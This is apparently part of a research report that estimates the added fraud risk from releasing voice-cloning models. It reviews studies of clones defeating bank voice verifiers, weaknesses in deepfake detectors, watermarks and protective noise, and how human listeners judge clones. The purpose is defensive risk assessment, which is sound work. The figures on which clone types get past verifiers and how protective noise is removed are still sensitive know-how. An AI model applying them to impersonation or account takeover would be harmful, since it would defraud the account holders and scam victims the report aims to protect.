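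*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses the entries of 53 teams in a competition with two tracks. One track asked teams to separate synthetic from genuine speech, and the other to build a complete verifier that accepts only the real target speaker. In each track, teams could either train only on the competition's data (plus one public set of speaker recordings for the verifiers) or also use outside data and large pretrained speech models.

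| Track | Measure | Organisers' reference system | Best entry, restricted data | Best entry, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect synthetic speech | EER | 29.12% | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Accept only the real target | a-DCF | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The reference system for detection was AASIST, retrained on the new data. Its equal error rate was 29.12%, compared with 1.13% on the 2019 data, a rough indication of how much harder the new test was. For the other track, the reference was the organisers' verifier with no countermeasure.

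The a-DCF scores in the table are the lowest each system could reach if its threshold were chosen after seeing the test results, which no bank can do. The organisers also scored the detectors at a threshold fixed in advance, and the best detector with outside data then did no better than one that accepts every clone, because its scores were on the wrong scale. A simple conversion of the scores mostly fixes this, but a bank would have to apply it for the detector to give any protection.

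An uplift estimate compares attacks against a fixed defence, whereas ASVspoof compares defences on a shared set of attacks. Its results for individual attacks still give developers reason for caution. Among teams restricted to the competition's data, the hardest attack to detect was an old system that joins recorded fragments, and the easiest were two recent zero-shot cloning systems. For teams with outside data, the old system became one of the easiest. A more natural voice therefore does not guarantee a higher spoof acceptance rate at a bank with a countermeasure, and the ranking of the generators can change when the bank updates its detector.

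### Two studies of clones against verifiers

The sharpest contrast between ordinary impostors and clones comes from *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026), a study by researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank. They trained a verifier with a widely used design, ECAPA-TDNN, on more than a million recordings. They set its threshold to accept 0.01% of ordinary impostors, which they describe as standard practice where regulations are strict.

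They then chose 25 men and 25 women from a public dataset of Mandarin speech and used 20 minutes of each person's speech to train three open-source cloning systems. Each system generated 20 minutes of speech in each voice.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech system A | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Text-to-speech system B | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Voice conversion system | 43.1% | 0.558 |

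Even the least successful cloning system got past the verifier more than 4,000 times as often as an ordinary impostor. A very low false acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that a verifier can resist clones.

The average similarity scores help explain why the three acceptance rates are so far apart. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The system averaging 0.598 got just over half its clones accepted and the one averaging 0.558 just under half, so the threshold was probably about 0.58 if the clones' scores spread evenly around their averages. Near the threshold, small gains in similarity raise acceptance a lot. The middle system averaged 0.04 higher than the weakest and had an acceptance rate 13 points higher. The strongest averaged another 0.08 higher, and its acceptance rate was a further 26 points higher. Developers often publish only the average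 similarity, from which readers can learn little about uplift unless they know the threshold.

Hong and colleagues describe their targets as commercial verification systems, but the only verifier in their method section is one they trained themselves. They don't report a false rejection rate, so it isn't clear how many genuine customers a bank using their threshold would turn away. They trained each system on 20 minutes of a person's speech, so their results reflect fine-tuning more than zero-shot cloning. They also tested a countermeasure, which had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the three systems it was trained on and did far worse on unfamiliar ones.

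Wang, Chen and colleagues, at Zhejiang University, tested far more voices and assumed an attacker with fewer resources, who has one short recording of the victim and uses cloning tools without fine-tuning. They made 435,870 clones of 7,182 people with three text-to-speech and two voice conversion systems, and tried them on three open-source verifiers. Text-to-speech clones passed 74% to 97% of the time, and voice conversion clones 4% to 50%. Against a commercial verifier from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, tested with fewer speakers, text-to-speech clones passed 68% to 81% of the time and voice conversion clones 27% to 42%. The victim's sex made no significant difference to the success rate, and age changed it by less than six percentage points.

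The team also tested live products with 18 volunteers, whose voices they cloned with two of the text-to-speech systems. On the messaging app WeChat, which accepts a voice as a login, the more successful system got 30% of attempts accepted. On an unnamed national bank's app, it got 45% accepted, and the researchers completed both a payment and a cash withdrawal. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked them to delay publication by six months. Both apps resisted clones better than most of the laboratory verifiers did, so laboratory rates probably overstate what a thief would achieve. Two smart speakers did worse, and one generator's clones passed as the owner on every attempt.

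### From acceptance rates to uplift

An uplift estimate compares the acceptance rate of a new model's clones with that of the best substitute's, so a rate of 83% or 97%, though alarming for a bank, is not enough by itself. Suppose 85% of a new model's clones pass a verifier, and 80% of the best substitute's clones pass the same verifier at the same threshold. The release adds 5 percentage points. Of 1,000 existing attempts that switch to the new model, 850 get past the voice check instead of 800.

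Wang and Chen's results allow a rough version of this comparison. The table below treats the most successful generator on each verifier as the new model and the second most successful as the best substitute.

| Verifier | Best generator | Runner-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source verifier 1 | 91.4% | 86.5% | 4.9 points |
| Open-source verifier 2 | 96.6% | 87.2% | 9.4 points |
| Open-source verifier 3 | 86.4% | 76.9% | 9.5 points |
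| iFLYTEK | 81.1% | 77.2% | 3.8 points |

Every generator in the table passes more than three-quarters of the time, yet the best one adds between 4 and 10 points. The ranking also depends on the verifier. The generator that came first on the third verifier came third on the other two open-source ones, so a developer who tested on a single verifier could easily have got the order wrong. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the researchers used one commercial generator on only 495 people due to its cost.

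The difference also depends on the threshold. Suppose the similarity scores of clones from an existing tool follow a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new model raises the average to 0.65.

| Threshold | Existing tool | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 points |
| 0.50 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 points |
| 0.60 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points |
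| 0.70 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points |

The same improvement in the model has an effect of 2 points at a bank with a lax threshold and 19 points at a bank with a stricter one. A developer who does not know which thresholds banks use can therefore measure only a range for this effect.

Banks usually allow more than one try, which changes the sum again. If attempts succeed independently with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

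$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If attempts are independent, a generator that succeeds on 80% of single attempts gets into 99.2% of accounts within three tries, and one that succeeds on 85% gets into 99.7%, so the 5-point advantage shrinks to half a point. The gap also shrank in the bank test. The two text-to-speech systems had 45% and 31% of single attempts accepted, but within three tries they got into 69% and 67% of accounts, a difference of one case because there were so few volunteers. Independent attempts would have given 84% and 68%, so the better system seems to have kept failing on the same people.

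On WeChat, which allows more than ten tries, the order reversed. The system that succeeded on 24% of attempts got into 81% of accounts within ten tries, while the one that succeeded on 30% of attempts got into 57%. The share of accounts breached is the better measure for estimating harm, because a victim loses as much whether the account is breached on the third try or the first.

Detecting small differences between models also takes large tests. A tester needs about 900 independent attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85% at the usual significance level. Clones of the same voice tend to succeed or fail together, so they amount to fewer independent attempts. A test with 7,000 speakers is large enough to settle a 5-point difference, but one with 50 is not.

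Despite these problems, benchmarks have one advantage for estimating uplift, because they can keep everything except the generator the same. *MUTE* (2026), a paper on protecting recordings from misuse, tested whether several text-to-speech models could still copy a voice from a protected recording. It gave each model the same 250 pairs of reference clip and text, and scored every result with one verifier at one fixed threshold. Many laboratory errors in such a test affect all the generators alike. For example, a verifier that is too easy to fool inflates both *s*₀ and *s*₁, but the order of the generators may still be right.

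The size of the gap between models is less reliable than their ranking, as the threshold table shows, and even the ranking can depend on the verifier. Developers can reduce much of this uncertainty by testing a new model and its strongest substitutes on several verifiers and at several thresholds, with and without a countermeasure, and both before and after fine-tuning. If the new model never leads by more than a point or two, that is good evidence that its quality effect on this route is small. If it leads by 15 points, the developer knows there is a problem but not how large it would be at a real bank. Neither result measures the volume effect.

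### What the tests leave out

Most of the attempts in these studies used clean audio and prepared sentences. ASVspoof 5 uses recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud in English. Its track for whole verifiers includes speech compressed as it would be on a phone network, but Hong and colleagues tested compression only on their detector. Wang and Chen's team cloned the voices of their 18 volunteers from recordings made under controlled conditions, and they note that a real attacker may have only noisy clips from social media. A phone line removes some of the detail that would expose a clone and some that identifies the customer, so it could widen or narrow the gap between two generators.

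None of the tests involved a conversation. The bank app in the Zhejiang study asked for a new string of random digits each time, which stops an old recording but not a system that can speak any text. On a phone call, a bank employee can ask an unexpected question, so a faster model might be much more useful than its substitutes even if it is no better at matching a voice. A test of prepared clips would show no uplift from that model.

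Banks also rarely rely on voice alone. The bank in the Zhejiang study had other checks, which the researchers did not try to defeat. They list text-message codes, tests for a live speaker and monitoring of unusual behaviour among the protections left out. If attackers get past those other checks in 10% of attempts, a lead of 5 percentage points on the voice check adds only half a point to the overall success rate.

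The largest gap in the evidence is how many accounts someone could still get into with a cloned voice. Wang, Chen and colleagues name JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and Barclays among the banks that have adopted voice authentication. They add that HSBC has suspended its Voice ID system, but many other institutions still rely on voice. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) covered how hard it is for banks to establish trust when software can imitate a customer's voice, face and behaviour. In October 2026, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore published *Voice cloning e banche* (2026), in which banks explained how they counter access with cloned voices.

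There seems to be no public count of the banks that still accept a voice as identification, or of the accounts behind them. These counts matter more to an uplift estimate than a few percentage points of acceptance rate, because the increase in acceptance is multiplied by the number of attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on accounts that a voice can open, half of them switch to the new model, and the model raises the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points. The release would cause 25 more successful thefts a year. If banks dropped voice checks until only 100 such attempts remained, the figure would be 2.5, and if every bank dropped them it would be zero, however good the model. Attackers could concentrate on the banks that still accept voices, so the number of attempts might fall more slowly than the number of banks.

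## Detecting synthetic speech, and whether releases help the detectors

A bank that still accepts voices as identification can run a synthetic speech detector alongside its speaker verifier, and newsrooms and social media companies can use similar detectors to check recordings. The better a detector recognises a cloning tool's output, the lower that tool's success rate. A common argument for publishing weights is that open models help researchers build better defences, including detectors.

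### How a detector works

Older detectors used hand-chosen measurements, such as how a recording's energy spreads across frequencies. Most of the best current detectors join a classifier to a pretrained speech encoder, a large network that has already learned the patterns of ordinary speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes one popular encoder that learned from 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in many languages, and another that learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours.

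For each short stretch of a recording, the encoder outputs a list of numbers. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, used a simple design that averages these lists into a single list, *a*. The classifier multiplies each number in *a* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the recording is synthetic:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

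Engineers train the detector on recordings labelled real or synthetic. They adjust *w*, *b* and usually the encoder, so that *p* rises for synthetic recordings and falls for real ones.

A detector trained on human and synthetic recordings can learn to use any difference between them, even one that other generators do not produce. For example, a vocoder may leave a faint regular pattern at high frequencies, while a token-based system may leave small rounding errors. If all the synthetic training clips came from one kind of vocoder, the detector can do well by relying only on that vocoder's marks, and it will probably classify speech without them as human.

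A new generator can therefore evade a detector because its speech is closer to human speech, or merely because its speech is unlike the detector's training examples. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) describes an earlier study that separated these two causes, calling them hardness and difference, and found that detectors had been overfitted to traces left by particular generators. More training data can fix the problem of difference, but it may not help against a generator that leaves few traces of any kind.

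In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) found that unfamiliarity also explained most of the errors they examined. They tested detectors on mixtures of speech and background sounds, either of which could be fake. The detectors caught fake background sounds more reliably than fake speech, mainly because some of the fake speech came from a source missing from their training data.

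### Unfamiliar generators and real recordings

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) reported the first large test outside the laboratory in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* They rebuilt twelve detector designs and trained them all on ASVspoof 2019. They then collected recordings of 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities, 17.2 hours fake and 20.7 hours genuine. The fakes came from clips openly presented as deepfakes, so the labels are reliable, but fraudsters' clips may differ.

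The design that did best on the laboratory data had an equal error rate of 1.2% there and 37% on the In-the-Wild dataset. No design got below about 34% on In-the-Wild, compared with 50% for guessing. Several did much worse than guessing, which means that features marking fake speech in the laboratory data were more common in real speech than in fake speech online. Training on all of the ASVspoof 2019 data barely helped.

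Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, repeated the exercise with recordings that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The audio part totals 56.5 hours in 42 languages. They tested three open-source detectors, then trained each further on 60% of the collection and tested it on the other 40%. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

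| Detector | Original laboratory test | Real recordings from 2024 | After further training on such recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Detector with a pretrained encoder | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The further training recovered most of the loss, but the same tools probably made fakes in both parts of the collection, so the last column may overstate the detectors' performance. The best commercial detector reached 0.93. That figure is also overstated, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labeled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed it was fake and something else about it sounded wrong. However, people tended to submit recordings they could not judge for themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than ordinary audio.

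An attacker can also mix real and synthetic speech. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough*, recorded 12 people and built clips that were human, cloned, fully synthetic or a mixture. Detectors that had not trained on mixtures handled them badly, and extra training on an existing spoofing dataset only partly helped. After training on the new dataset, the best design classified more than 97% of clips correctly. This shows that a detector can learn a kind of fake it has seen, but it is weak evidence about new kinds because the dataset has only 12 speakers and uses mostly one cloning method.

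Results pooled across generators can hide a serious weakness. If a detector catches 99% of clips from nine generators and 10% from a tenth, its average is about 90%, but a fraudster who uses the tenth will get through nine times out of ten. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests eight detectors against each of 17 generators separately. No detector was reliable against all 17, and newer kinds of generator, including those that use flow matching, consistently evaded the strongest detectors.

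Singh and colleagues found the same unevenness in January 2026 when they tested four detectors on 12,000 clips from three recent generators. They also reported near-perfect results for a detector from UncovAI, the company where they work, and those results need independent confirmation. Hong and colleagues ran a smaller test on eight recent generators, most of them closed or available only as demonstrations. They doubt that adding each new generator to detectors' training data can fully solve the problem, because attackers can combine methods in ways the data does not cover.

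### Putting a limit on the error

A test on a few hundred clips leaves it unclear how many others would get through. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, tried to calculate a limit on the miss rate for each generator. They generated between 3,000 and 200,000 clips per text-to-speech system and recorded *Z*, the probability that their detector gave to each clip being human. The detector misses a clip when *Z* is above one half. For any positive number *t*, a standard result called the Chernoff inequality says that

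$$P(Z>\tfrac12)\le e^{-t/2}\,E\!\left[e^{tZ}\right]$$

where *E* means the average over all clips the generator could produce. The researchers estimated that average in several batches, took the largest, divided it by a safety factor below 1, and chose the *t* that gave the lowest limit. They then trained the detector on a tenth of each generator's clips and repeated the calculation on the rest.

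| Generator | Upper limit on the miss rate | After training on its clips |
|---|---|---|
| Open system A | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Open system B | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| Open system C | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| Open system D | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Proprietary system A | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Proprietary system B | 14.5% | 7.2% |

These limits can be far above the true miss rates. If a detector gives every clip a *Z* of 0 or 1 and misses a share *q*, the lowest limit the inequality allows is 2√(*q*(1−*q*)). For a detector that misses 1% of clips, that is about 20%, and the safety factor raises it further. The 33.1% for the first proprietary system could reflect a true miss rate below 1%. The safety factor also varied between generators, so ranking them by these figures is risky. Each generator's factor was the same before and after training, so the improvement in every row is better evidence than the limits themselves.

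In the team's separate test of cloning from reference clips, the average limit was 1.5% for a system whose output was already in the detector's training data and 41.7% for another system. After further training on a tenth of the second system's clips, its figure fell only to 35.3%, so a tenth is not always enough.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when synthetic calls are rare. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of synthetic calls and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million calls, 100 are synthetic and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

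In general, if *π* is the share of calls that are synthetic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

| Synthetic calls | Share of alarms that are right, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 20 | 82.6% |

The last row uses the share of fakes assumed by the ASVspoof 5 cost measure, so a detector that looks useful there could overwhelm a call centre where fakes are much rarer. If 1 call in 10,000 is fake, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be right. The detector with the highest AUC in Chandra and colleagues' table wrongly flagged 12.2% of genuine clips and missed 18.2% of fakes. On the same million calls, it would raise about 122,000 false alarms and find 82 of the 100 fakes.

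A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, depending on what a bank does after each alarm. If an employee spends two minutes on an extra check, the 9,999 false alarms take 333 hours, or 3.7 hours for each fake caught, which may be worth it if a successful theft costs thousands of dollars. The bank could also run the detector only on riskier calls, such as requests to send a large sum to a new account. If 1 in 100 of those calls is synthetic, nearly half the alarms will be correct.

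A bank that can tolerate only a few false alarms will set a strict threshold for flagging speech as synthetic, and will miss more clones. The useful figure for an uplift estimate is therefore the share of clones that pass at a false alarm rate the bank would accept. The equal error rate can make a detector look more protective than it would be in use.

### Watermarks and protective noise

A watermark avoids the problem of unfamiliar marks, because the developer chooses the mark and gives checkers the software to find it. To be useful, it has to survive compression, phone lines and deliberate attempts to remove it. On a hosted service, the developer can add the watermark to every clip after generation, but someone who runs open weights can leave it out.

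This makes measured robustness a poor guide to the protection an open model's watermark offers. Suppose software still detects the watermark in 99% of watermarked clips after a phone call, but fraudsters generate nine in ten of their clips without it. The software then detects fewer than 10% of their clips, and a better watermark could raise that figure by at most 0.1 percentage points. A better watermark would add much more protection to a hosted service, and so widen the gap in harm between hosting a model and publishing its weights.

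Protective noise changes the reference clip instead. Before posting a recording, a person adds a small disturbance that listeners barely notice but that shifts the speaker embedding a cloning model calculates, so the clone sounds like somebody else. Fan and colleagues tested three ways of making the noise on recordings of 25 people. They used six cloning systems and 739 clones that had fooled at least one of two verifiers when the recordings were unprotected.

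| Recording used for cloning | Clones accepted by verifier 1 | Clones accepted by verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 4% to 15% | 4% to 16% |
| Protected, then cleaned with the best earlier method | 60% | 65% |
| Protected, then cleaned with the researchers' method | 71% | 82% |

The first row gives the range of averages for the three kinds of noise, and the other rows average over all three. The second verifier still accepted more than 80% of clones when the protector designed the noise with knowledge of the clean-up method. In a listening test with 20 people, the clean-up made clones sound more like the target.

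Protective noise has another weakness that better design may not fix. Once an attacker has saved a protected recording, its owner cannot strengthen the noise, but the attacker can wait for better cloning and clean-up tools. The noise also does not protect recordings that are already online without it. It may deter a careless attacker, but a developer should not count on it to lower a determined attacker's success rate.

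### What detectors gain from an open model

*VoiceCraft* (2024), a paper by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand, presents a model that edits recorded speech and clones a voice from about three seconds of audio. The paper acknowledges that criminals could use the model for impersonation and fraud, but argues that publishing it would "catalyze the development of more robust countermeasures". The researchers also promised to work on detection and watermarking.

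Eight days after VoiceCraft's release, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine and restricted it to selected partners. The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* presented the open model as evidence that OpenAI's caution was out of date. But that argument concerns the availability of substitutes, and would hold even if VoiceCraft did not help detectors.

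Detectors gain from training on new models' output. Wang and colleagues, at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, used a dataset of 54 text-to-speech systems from the past eight years, grouped into batches by when they joined the dataset. Their strongest detector had an equal error rate of 0.40% on the oldest batch and 6.42% on the newest. They then trained it further on synthetic speech from one batch at a time, with an equal amount of real speech, and remeasured its error on the newest batch.

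| Source of the extra synthetic speech | Error on the newest batch after training on half an hour | After training on 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest batch | 6.38% | 3.99% |
| Batch just before the newest | 6.37% | 1.52% |
| Newest batch | 6.35% | 0.57% |

Training a detector on eight hours of speech from the newest systems cut its error by more than 90%, while half an hour hardly changed it. Speech from the previous batch of systems gave most of the same improvement, perhaps because the two batches use similar techniques. The benefit of a release to detectors, like its misuse uplift, therefore depends on which models are already available. It is largest when the new model works differently from those the detectors were trained on, and small when it is another version of a familiar design.

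The test has some weaknesses. The dataset does not label its speakers, so the same voices may appear in training and testing. The real speech for both also came from one collection. The extra real speech may explain part of the gain from the oldest batch.

None of this training used the generators' weights. The researchers needed only labelled recordings, and for another experiment they downloaded clips from the demonstration pages of 12 systems. In Kushnir and colleagues' test, detectors improved on the two proprietary systems about as much as on three of the four open ones. Chandra and colleagues' detectors improved greatly after training on clips from the internet, though the researchers often could not tell which tool had made a clip.

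A developer could therefore give detector makers most of this benefit by publishing many labelled clips or offering free use of a hosted model. The clips would need to cover many voices, languages and recording conditions, and eight hours of them is a better target than the handful on a typical demonstration page.

Weights, unlike a fixed set of clips, let researchers generate as much speech as they like without the developer's permission and study fine-tuned versions of a model, which may leave different marks in their speech. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that access to weights also helps protect recordings against cloning. Against one cloning system, about 40% of clones still passed verification when the protective noise came from a method that did not use the system's internals, while none passed with two methods that did. The methods differ in other ways, so access may not explain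 the whole gap. After the researchers' clean-up, however, the verifiers accepted at least as many clones when the protector had used the internals (66% to 86%) as when it had not (63% to 78%).

Releasing a new voice model helps detection only if it helps detectors catch speech made with other tools. If the developer had kept the model private and no attacker had it, nobody would need to detect its output. A benefit for detecting other tools' speech is plausible because training on one batch helped with the next.

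In the earlier invented example, where a release adds $11,000 of harm a year, 500 existing attempts still use older tools and cause $10,000 of harm. Even if the release helped detectors stop all 500, that would not offset the added harm. A small improvement in detection would be enough for the model that few scammers adopt, which adds only $800 of harm. Cutting the older tools' success rate from 2% to 1.9% would prevent about $990 of harm across the 990 attempts that still use them.

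### How long detectors take to catch up

The argument for openness also depends on speed, since attackers can use a published model before detectors adapt. No published study seems to have measured how many months this lag lasts for voice. Research on images and video suggests that detectors lose accuracy quickly without updates. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025), image detectors did no better than chance within about three steps along a sequence of new generators. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that video detectors needed new examples of at least 100 people for the best results on new fakes.

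A generator's age may matter less for detection than how unfamiliar it is to the detector. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested a detector on 21 face generators released between 2016 and 2024. Newer generators tended to be harder to detect, but after controlling for how well the detector recognised each generator, age had almost no effect on the error in the detector's confidence. The sample is small, and voices may differ from faces. If the pattern holds for voice, a release in a familiar style would cause a short lag in detection or none, and a new type of model would cause a longer one.

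Defenders have to notice when the fakes change. Wang and colleagues compared the numbers a detector computes for incoming fakes with those for older fakes, and found that newer systems tended to be further from the older ones. This happened even where their strongest detector still made no errors, so the distance could warn defenders before the detector starts to fail. But somebody would first have to pick out suspected fakes from the incoming calls.

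Defenders then have to collect and label examples, retrain the detector, check it for false alarms and install it. *ICLAD* (2026) describes repeated retraining as expensive and unsustainable, and notes that privacy makes real-world speech hard to obtain. It instead proposes showing a general audio model some labelled examples at the moment of use, without retraining it. This could shorten the lag, but defenders would still need examples. Institutions can also be slow. The bank in the Zhejiang University study, for example, asked for a six-month delay.

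The lag enters the uplift formula through *s*₁, the new model's success rate. If a share *s*ᵤ of attempts succeeds before detectors catch up and *s*ᵥ afterwards, and the lag is *T* months, the average for the first year is

$$s_1=\frac{T\,s_u+(12-T)\,s_v}{12}$$

The same invented example has 1,000 existing attempts, half of which switch to the new model, 200 new attempts, and a loss of $1,000 per success. Suppose the new model succeeds 3% of the time until detectors catch up, and then 2% of the time, the same rate as existing tools.

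| Lag | Average *s*₁ in the first year | Quality effect | Volume effect | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 months | 2.25% | $1,250 | $4,500 | $5,750 |
| 6 months | 2.5% | $2,500 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| 12 months | 3% | $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |

Each month of lag adds about $580. A developer could remove much of the quality effect by giving detector makers eight hours of speech several months before publishing, so that they start before the attackers, but the volume effect would remain.

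The calculation assumes that a detector checks the call. Banks can install one, but distress scams usually target private phones, and the largest detectors are too big to run there. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* proposes a small detector that runs locally in a web browser, but this would not screen an ordinary phone call. If no detector checks the call, better detectors don't change the scammer's success rate, and the 12-month row applies no matter how early the developer shares samples.

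## What cloned voices do to human listeners

Without an automatic detector, the person who answers a distress scam call has to judge whether the voice is real. The uplift from a better cloning model then depends on how much more often people believe the clone and how much more often they pay.

A voice can sound human without sounding like a particular person, and a listener who accepts it as that person can still refuse to send money. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes detecting an artificial recording from deciding whose voice it resembles. Most experiments measure one of these judgments, and few measure what the listener does next.

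### Whether the voice sounds human

Most experiments before 2025 used generators that are now old. In one that Sun and colleagues describe, listeners detected about 73% of fakes in English and Mandarin. Commercial clones have since become harder to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a service from the company ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans, then played clips averaging about five seconds to 300 listeners. The listeners recognised 60.8% of the clones as artificial and 67.4% of the real voices as real.

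A smaller experiment found almost no ability to tell them apart. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 people with the same company's tool, from about four minutes of speech each, and played single sentences to 50 British listeners. The listeners called 62% of the real voices human, and 58% of the clones. The researchers summarised this with a standard measure of sensitivity:

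$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of real voices that listeners call human, and *F* is the share of synthetic voices they call human. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A listener who cannot tell the difference has a *d′* of 0, even if they call nearly everything human or nearly everything fake. For cloned voices, *d′* was 0.10, which is too close to 0 for a test with 50 listeners to show that they could tell clones from real voices. Synthetic voices that did not imitate a particular person were much easier to spot, with a *d′* of 1.30.

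*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest recent experiment, used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on 138 speech generators, and compared them with results from a 2021 version of the game.

| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices called human | Synthetic voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 62% | 58% |
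| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 472 | 73% | 27% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |

Lavan's team stripped breaths and background noise from every clip, real or cloned. Those are among the cues that Barrington's listeners reported using most, so removing them may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, also found that listeners did better than chance. The claim that people can no longer hear any difference between real and cloned voices is therefore too strong, at least for attentive listeners with decent audio.

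Müller and Choong's players caught about as many fakes in 2026 as in 2021, but they trusted real voices much less. Players caught 76.8% of fakes from flow-matching models, 65.9% from systems that generate speech token by token as a language model does, and 61.3% from commercial services. These are averages over many systems, and the game showed players the more convincing ones more often, so a developer would still have to test its own model.

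Only one of these listening studies used scam scripts. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and an AI voice service read the same 10- to 15-second openings of fraudulent calls. The 22 listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. The study used two artificial and two human voices, none of them clones, so the result may be specific to those four voices.

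Listeners seem to do better with longer, less scripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, Barrington's team found a median accuracy of 56.7% on scripted clips and 76.7% on unscripted ones. Length and scripting overlapped too much for the team to separate their effects. Still, a test that uses only short, read-aloud sentences would miss any improvement in spontaneous speech.

### Whether it sounds like the right person

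A frightened parent is probably asking whether a voice is their child's, not whether it is synthetic, and clones are more convincing on identity. Barrington's team played pairs of clips to a separate group of 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether both clips came from the same person.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 public figures. The clips averaged 11.6 seconds, and the clones came from another commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3. The table gives the median listener's rate of "same person" answers for Barrington's study and the share of all answers that were "same person" for Tang and Groh's.

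| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

The studies differ on how well listeners can tell whether two clips have the same speaker, probably because Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts. When both of their clips came from a single recording, listeners answered "same person" 91% of the time. The results for clones are closer. On a scale where a human soundalike is 0 and the real speaker is 100, clones score 81 in Barrington's study and 77 in Tang and Groh's.

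The similarity scores that developers publish only partly predict these judgments. Tang and Groh compared listeners' answers with scores from 11 speech models, and the best model accounted for 61% of the explainable variation. One verifier with a 12% equal error rate matched human judgments as well as verifiers with rates below 2%. High-scoring clones also sounded like the right person less often than expected from real recordings with similar scores. A developer who relies on the score alone may therefore overestimate how convincing a clone is to people and misjudge how much more convincing it is than a substitute.

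In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less like the originals than clones of standard speakers. Embedding distances showed no such gap after accounting for each speaker's natural variation. A new model that preserved accents could therefore make clones of accented speakers more convincing without improving its embedding-based score.

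Both of these identity studies used mostly unfamiliar voices. In Tang and Groh's, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of judgments. Relatives might catch errors that strangers miss, because they have years of memory to compare a clone with, and earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people match familiar voices more accurately. But Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher interviewed in Arshad (2026), *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, argues that people drop their defences when a voice merely resembles someone they know.

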